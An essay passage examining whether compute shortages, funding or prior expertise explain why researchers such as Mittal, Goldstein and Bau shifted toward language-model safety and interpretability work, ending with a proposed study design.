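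Mittal, a security researcher, was already looking for weak points in protective systems before he studied language models. He co-authored the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues on how fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. He and Xiangyu Qi then worked with others on *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which found that safety training often affects little beyond the opening of a model's reply. Mittal told O'Regan (2025), in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, that "the safety mechanisms that should prevent harm are very fragile".

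Princeton Engineering lists five sources of support for that second paper: the university's language model cluster, the Center for AI Safety's cluster, a Princeton innovation grant, a grant from OpenAI's programme on controlling very capable AI, and a research grant programme at CSET. The Center for AI Safety and OpenAI offered their support specifically for safety. The Princeton cluster, as described, had no such condition.

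Princeton's cluster was large for a university. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Photo* (2024) reports that it had 300 H100s, intended for larger projects on language models. The whole cluster would take about 20 months to complete the 70-billion-parameter run, so no group there could compete with a frontier developer. But the cluster could have trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model like Kolter's in about 14 hours.

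A shortage of compute is therefore a weak explanation for this group's choice of subject. Funding is a better one, since two of the group's five funders specifically wanted safety research. But security experts were natural applicants for that money, so a grant may have determined which security problem the group studied next without creating its interest in security.

### Tom Goldstein at Maryland

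Goldstein's case is better evidence about money and labels than about experiments. *Thomas Goldstein*, a profile from the University of Maryland's institute for advanced computing (UMIACS), describes research on large-scale optimisation and distributed algorithms, with uses in medical scanning. Optimisation means finding the best solution among many. Training a network and searching for its failures both depend on it, so a mathematician with this skill can do either.

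Tom Goldstein directs the University of Maryland's Center for Machine Learning, which opened in 2019, and is a lead faculty member of an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society. According to the university's page *Tom Goldstein*, the institute, a $20 million project funded by the National Science Foundation, was announced in May 2023. That was less than six months after ChatGPT came out. Universities usually need longer than that to plan an institute of this size and get it through review, so work on the proposal probably began before ChatGPT's release.

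If so, a large sum for trustworthy AI was already available before chatbots became fashionable. This supports the idea that funding was an influence, although "trustworthy" covers privacy, fairness and law as well as the safety of language models. The profile does not mention language models. Using university biographies to measure the shift towards safety research would miss researchers whose biographies describe their older work.

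### David Bau at Northeastern

Bau spent more than a decade as an engineer at Google before completing a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2021. In 2017 he and his colleagues published Network Dissection, a way of measuring how closely individual parts of an image network correspond to things a person would recognise. In a blog post that April, more than five years before ChatGPT, Bau (2017) called it the first step in "a longer research program I want to pursue".

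None of the 13 conference papers on neural networks from 2017 to 2021 that Bau lists in *Publications* was mainly about a language model. Twelve dealt with images, and the other was a survey of explanation methods.

His work on editing models makes the inheritance especially easy to follow:

- In 2020, he and his colleagues changed a rule inside a finished image generator by altering its weights directly, without training it on new data.
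- In 2021, they applied the idea to an image classifier.
- In 2022, they located where a language model called GPT-J stores a fact and changed it, so that the model treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome.

The researchers had to adapt the method each time, but they still aimed to find the part responsible for a behaviour and change it. Bau was also working on models that had already been trained in 2020, when he was studying images, so a shortage that appeared only with large language models could not have pushed him into that kind of work.

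#### How the safety label arrived

Bau presented the same technique under different titles, and the list of talks in his curriculum vitae suggests that he chose the titles partly to suit the audience. In June 2022 he gave a talk called "Direct Model Editing" at a workshop on AI for content creation, and that December he spoke about the technique at a machine learning safety workshop. In January 2023 he presented it to a Harvard group as "AI Alignment, Model Interpretation, and Direct Model Editing". That month he also spoke about it at Google and the drug company AstraZeneca, under titles that did not mention alignment. In March he spoke at a student safety retreat on "AI Safety and the Need for National Deep Inference infrastructure".

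This was not necessarily opportunism, because safety groups had started inviting him and he had good reason to explain why his work mattered to them. He had also spoken at a meeting on trustworthy and robust AI in 2019. But a count of talks with "safety" or "alignment" in the title would show a sudden change of subject in the winter of 2022–23, when his research had changed much less.

The first paper on his list with "safely" in the title, a workshop paper on testing language model agents, appeared later in 2023. More recent work is closer to what most people would call safety, including a 2025 paper on how models represent harmfulness and refusal. But none of his seven conference papers for 2026 has safety, harm or alignment in its title. They cover topics such as how models filter lists and track what characters in a story believe. His group also still studies image generators.

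Compute mainly affected the size of the models Bau could study. He describes large-scale AI as difficult and expensive to study, and he responded by setting up NDIF, the shared service described earlier, so that he and others could continue the same kind of research on larger models. On an earlier version of his laboratory's website, he wrote that understanding networks had become more urgent as they had become more powerful. This concern may have strengthened an interest he already had.

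### How far inherited skill explains the change

Kolter's and Bau's publication lists best support the argument that groups carried over skills they already had, because they show the relevant methods in use years before ChatGPT. Mittal's background in security also fits. Goldstein's background in mathematics is compatible with the argument, but optimisation is useful in so many subjects that his skill in it is a weak predictor of his choice of topic.

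The lists for Kolter and Bau give little evidence that a shortage of computing power had influenced their choice of research before 2022. It could have done, since universities' share of the largest models had been falling since the early 2010s, and a professor who took up robustness in 2018 might already have been avoiding expensive research. But Kolter came to robustness from energy and control, not from building the largest networks of the day, and Bau came from industry and began with interpretability. Neither list contains a large training programme that stops when costs rise.

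A group's existing skills are also an imperfect explanation, because they could explain almost any outcome. If Kolter had returned to power grids in 2023, his earlier energy papers would have looked just as much like the cause. His skills made several subjects easy to enter, so something else must have made chatbots the most attractive. The obvious candidates are the new models themselves and the funders and companies that wanted the work done.

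Labels are also unreliable evidence that a researcher has changed his mind. Schmidt Sciences, which funds Kolter, describes him in almost identical words on two pages, but lists him under a programme called "AI Safety Science" on one and "Science of Trustworthy AI" on the other. Someone sorting grants by title could count him as a safety researcher based on the first page but not the second.

The histories of well-known professors may also not represent the people who followed them. Researchers who already had suitable methods had a head start in attacking or dissecting language models. Inherited skill mattered less for a student who published a first jailbreaking paper in 2024, because that student could copy a published method and download the code. The student may have had four GPUs and few alternatives, or may simply have liked the subject. Scarcity could have strongly influenced the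 much larger number of people who joined later, even if it had little influence on the pioneers.

A researcher could test this by drawing several hundred authors at random from the jailbreaking and interpretability papers of 2023 and 2024, then reading what each had published before 2022. Authors with earlier work on security, robustness or model analysis would support the explanation that people moved into this research because they already had the skills. Those who had trained large models at a university and then stopped would support the explanation that they lacked computing power, especially if colleagues with more GPUs had carried on. The study should also include people who had the same backgrounds in 2021 but never took up safety, because the four histories here lack that comparison and a larger sample alone would not provide it.
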